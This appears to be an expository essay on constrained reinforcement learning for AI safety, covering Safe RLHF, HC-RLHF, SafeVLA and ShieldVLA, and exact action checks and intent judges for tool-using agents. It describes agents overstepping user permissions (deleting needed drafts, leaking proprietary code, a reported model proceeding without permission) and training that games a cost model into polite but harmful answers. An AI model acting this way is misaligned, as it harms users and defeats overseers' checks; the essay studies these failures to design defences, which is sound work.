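In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers overall, so they must decide whether a thorough answer to a dangerous question beats a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked 70 annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness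 reward and the safety label, so a helpfulness model cannot replace a cost model.

The reward model is trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, is trained on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The rankings indicate which of two answers is more harmful, and the labels set the zero point, so that harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The training objective uses $1/(1+e^{-C})$ as the probability that an answer is harmful, so a cost of 0 corresponds to 50% and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

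Dai and colleagues first wrote down a hard constraint, $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average cost. Training then follows the usual multiplier loop with PPO, except that the multiplier changes by a factor:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\lambda\,(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

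In the first round, the multiplier $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01, so an average cost 5 above the limit raised $\lambda$ by about 5% per update.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and repeated the procedure three times. In each round they generated answers with the current model, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the loop. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's answers after the third round. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful.

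The fall in harmful answers does not show how much the multiplier contributed, because the new prompts and fresh labels must have helped too. Dai and colleagues tested its effect more directly by training models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one objective at the expense of the other. The language model GPT-4, acting as judge, rated weights of 1 and 2 better than these but still worse than the adjustable multiplier.

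The main reason to think these methods carry over is that the designer states a limit and the training loop finds the penalty weight. The designer must still choose the limit, which Dai and colleagues set to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled whether the loop should find the weight.

### Harmless answers can offset harmful ones

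Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers. Harmless answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones, so even a limit of zero is not a hard constraint. For example, a chatbot that gives half its answers at a cost of −10 and half at +4 has an average cost of −3, which meets the strictest limit in the experiment. Yet the cost model rates each answer in the second half as about 98% likely to be harmful. The constraint would have allowed such a chatbot, although the trained models behaved nothing like it.

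Signed costs do have a practical advantage, because the multiplier can fall again once the average cost is below the limit. A designer who wanted a clearer limit could assign a cost of 1 to each harmful answer and 0 to each harmless one, so that the average cost would be the rate of harmful answers. But making a harmful answer less harmful would then not reduce its cost. Finer information seems to matter, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the raw scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

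A chatbot with a low average rate of harmful answers can still give many of them. At a rate of 2.45%, a chatbot that answers 100 independent prompts like those in the evaluation has a 92% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. Many of these prompts were chosen to provoke harm, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer harmful answers.

The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds had an accuracy of 85.83%, misclassifying about one in seven test answers. Its accuracy during training may be worse, because training pushes the policy towards answers with a high reward and a low predicted cost. If the cost model detects blunt instructions for a crime but not polite ones, training removes the blunt ones and may encourage the polite ones, so the measured cost falls while the harm remains. Collecting new labels in every round helps to correct this.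 The 2.45% figure does not depend on the cost model because people labelled those answers.

### Testing the average before release

Safe RLHF offers no assurance that the final model meets even its average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then generates answers to the $m$ prompts it set aside and computes an upper confidence bound on their average cost,

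$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the sample average, $\sigma$ the sample standard deviation and $t$ a quantile of Student's t distribution. If $U$ is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is then at most $\delta$, provided that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rephrase requests to evade detection can break the second assumption.

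With $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 training prompts, none of 30 trials returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad model. In a second experiment, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison once and caution against inferring a failure rate from it. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties.

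The guarantee covers the average learned cost, which is a long way from a guarantee against harm. Suppose 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound is about −0.1, so the model passes at a limit of zero, although 48% of its answers have a positive cost if the costs are normally distributed. (The actual models did far better, and the cost model rated 97% to 99% of their answers safe.)

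A cost of zero is also a less reliable boundary between harmful and harmless answers than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. The comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so they don't determine where the boundary lies. Adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well.

Other successors change the constraint or the training method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original multiplier scheme to models that also process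 images. None of these methods addresses agents that act over many steps, and Dai and colleagues left even multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. SafeVLA, introduced in 2025, treats the training of such models as a CMDP with a separate budget for each safety cost. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA also defines unsafe events, provokes them in test scenes and turns them into costs. Many of these costs are tied to particular steps, so the problem is more like Safety Gymnasium than chat.

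SafeVLA has met the same objections as other Lagrangian methods. *VLSA* (2025) argues that SafeVLA treats safety as a soft objective, and proposes an explicit constraint layer that acts while the robot runs. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to the average-cost limit and the oscillating multiplier. Like Safe Score Matching, their method trains a reachability critic and lets the policy pursue reward only where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe. Despite its name, the method does not use a shield to filter the robot's actions.

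The critic needs a safety margin for every camera frame. For two of the navigation tasks, a separate vision-language model answers five questions about each frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The margin is a weighted sum of the answers, calibrated against one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. Labelling whole episodes takes little work, but it makes the calibration rough, because every frame gets its episode's label and the harmless first frames of a run that ends in a crash count as unsafe.

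Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's cumulative cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. This is good evidence that separating safety from reward helps agents that act over many steps. It does not establish a hard constraint, since violations remain, and Tayal and Nambi present safety as a measured result because the critic has estimation errors. ShieldVLA still uses a multiplier, so the strength of the safety update rises and falls with the average cost, but the multiplier now affects only states that the critic estimates to be unsafe.

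*SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid dangerous practice by training the robot in a learned video model that predicts future costs.

### No complete model of an open computer

A language-model agent can reply in text or call a tool, for instance to read a file or book a flight. *CoVe* (2026) defines the state to include the computer environment's condition and the user's hidden intent, so the agent observes only part of the state. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tools accept free-form text, which makes the set of actions unbounded, and that tool results are random. By comparison, the game for the hot-water tank had 602 states.

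A shield needs a complete model of the safety-relevant transitions, which nobody can supply for an open computer environment. A command can start another program, a website can change between two visits, and the recipient of an email can act on it. A language model can generate plausible tool results, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) uses one to simulate whole environments for training. But a shield computed from such a simulator would treat any result the simulator never produces as impossible.

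The remaining option is to train the agent and hope that its average behaviour is good enough. However, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training over many steps did not consistently improve the quality of single actions, and that its benefits could shrink when the agent had few steps available. An agent might succeed more often because it has learned to recover from mistakes, but some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

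### Rules that a program can check exactly

Some rules can be enforced without a model of the environment because they concern only the agent's own actions. If an agent must never write to the payroll folder, a program can check the path in each write request and refuse any that fall inside that folder. For a spending cap, the program can track the remaining budget and refuse any call whose price exceeds it.

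Checking one step ahead is enough for this agent, though it was not for the car on the circuit. The agent can always decline to write or to spend, so it never reaches a state from which a violation is unavoidable. The check can therefore enforce a hard constraint, even during training.

However, every relevant action must pass through the check, which takes some engineering. A shortcut with an unrelated name can point to the payroll folder, so the program has to resolve the path before checking it. If the agent can write and run its own scripts, the operating system has to check each file access as it happens, because the text of a script may not show which files it will open. When a tool's price is known only after it is used, the program must reserve the maximum price in advance.

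Exact checks can also cover the order of actions. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) defines an agent by a diagram of possible steps, lets a language model choose among them and restricts the choices with temporal-logic rules. The agent, Autogrammar, learns the formal grammar of a language from documentation and execution data, and one rule forbids it from using the test data during training. The method enforces the rules by rejection sampling, which discards each forbidden choice and samples another from the model. If each proposal is independently permitted with probability $q$, this takes $1/q$ attempts on average, or 100 when $q = 0.01$. If $q = 0$, it never finishes, so the designer needs a fallback.

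Rules about information are harder to enforce. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a better repair by sending proprietary source code to an external tool. A filter can find exact copies of the code but may miss a paraphrase. The designer could instead track whether the agent has read any private code and block all external tools once it has. A program can check this stricter rule exactly, but it also blocks many harmless requests.

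The record must also be complete. The same paper points out that CMDP methods usually assume the constraint is already available as a cost, label, preference or observation. In a multi-agent system, one agent may pass on outdated permissions or make an unlogged tool call. The cost then omits the breach, and this error is present before training begins.

### Whether an action exceeds what the user meant

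Whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on what the user wants, which a check of the action alone cannot determine. For example, an agent asked to tidy a project folder might delete the old drafts. Some users would want this, but a user who needed the drafts for a legal dispute would not, even though the command, path and permissions would be the same. CoVe addresses this in training by fixing the user's requirements as explicit constraints and checking the agent's tool calls against them after the conversation, but real users seldom list their requirements.

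*LCO* (2026) uses a language model to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent used methods that contradict implicit human expectations. Such a judge is another learned cost model. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions go beyond what the user intended, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it misses one and raises about 50 false alarms. Those error rates may be acceptable under an average limit, but a judge that misses violations cannot enforce a hard constraint.

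OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is evidence that keeping agents within authorised limits remains unsolved, though it is not a test of CMDP methods.

Designers can make part of the problem checkable by requiring the user's confirmation for every deletion, payment or outgoing message. A program can enforce this rule exactly without knowing what the user meant. But the rule protects users less if they stop reading the requests after seeing many of them.
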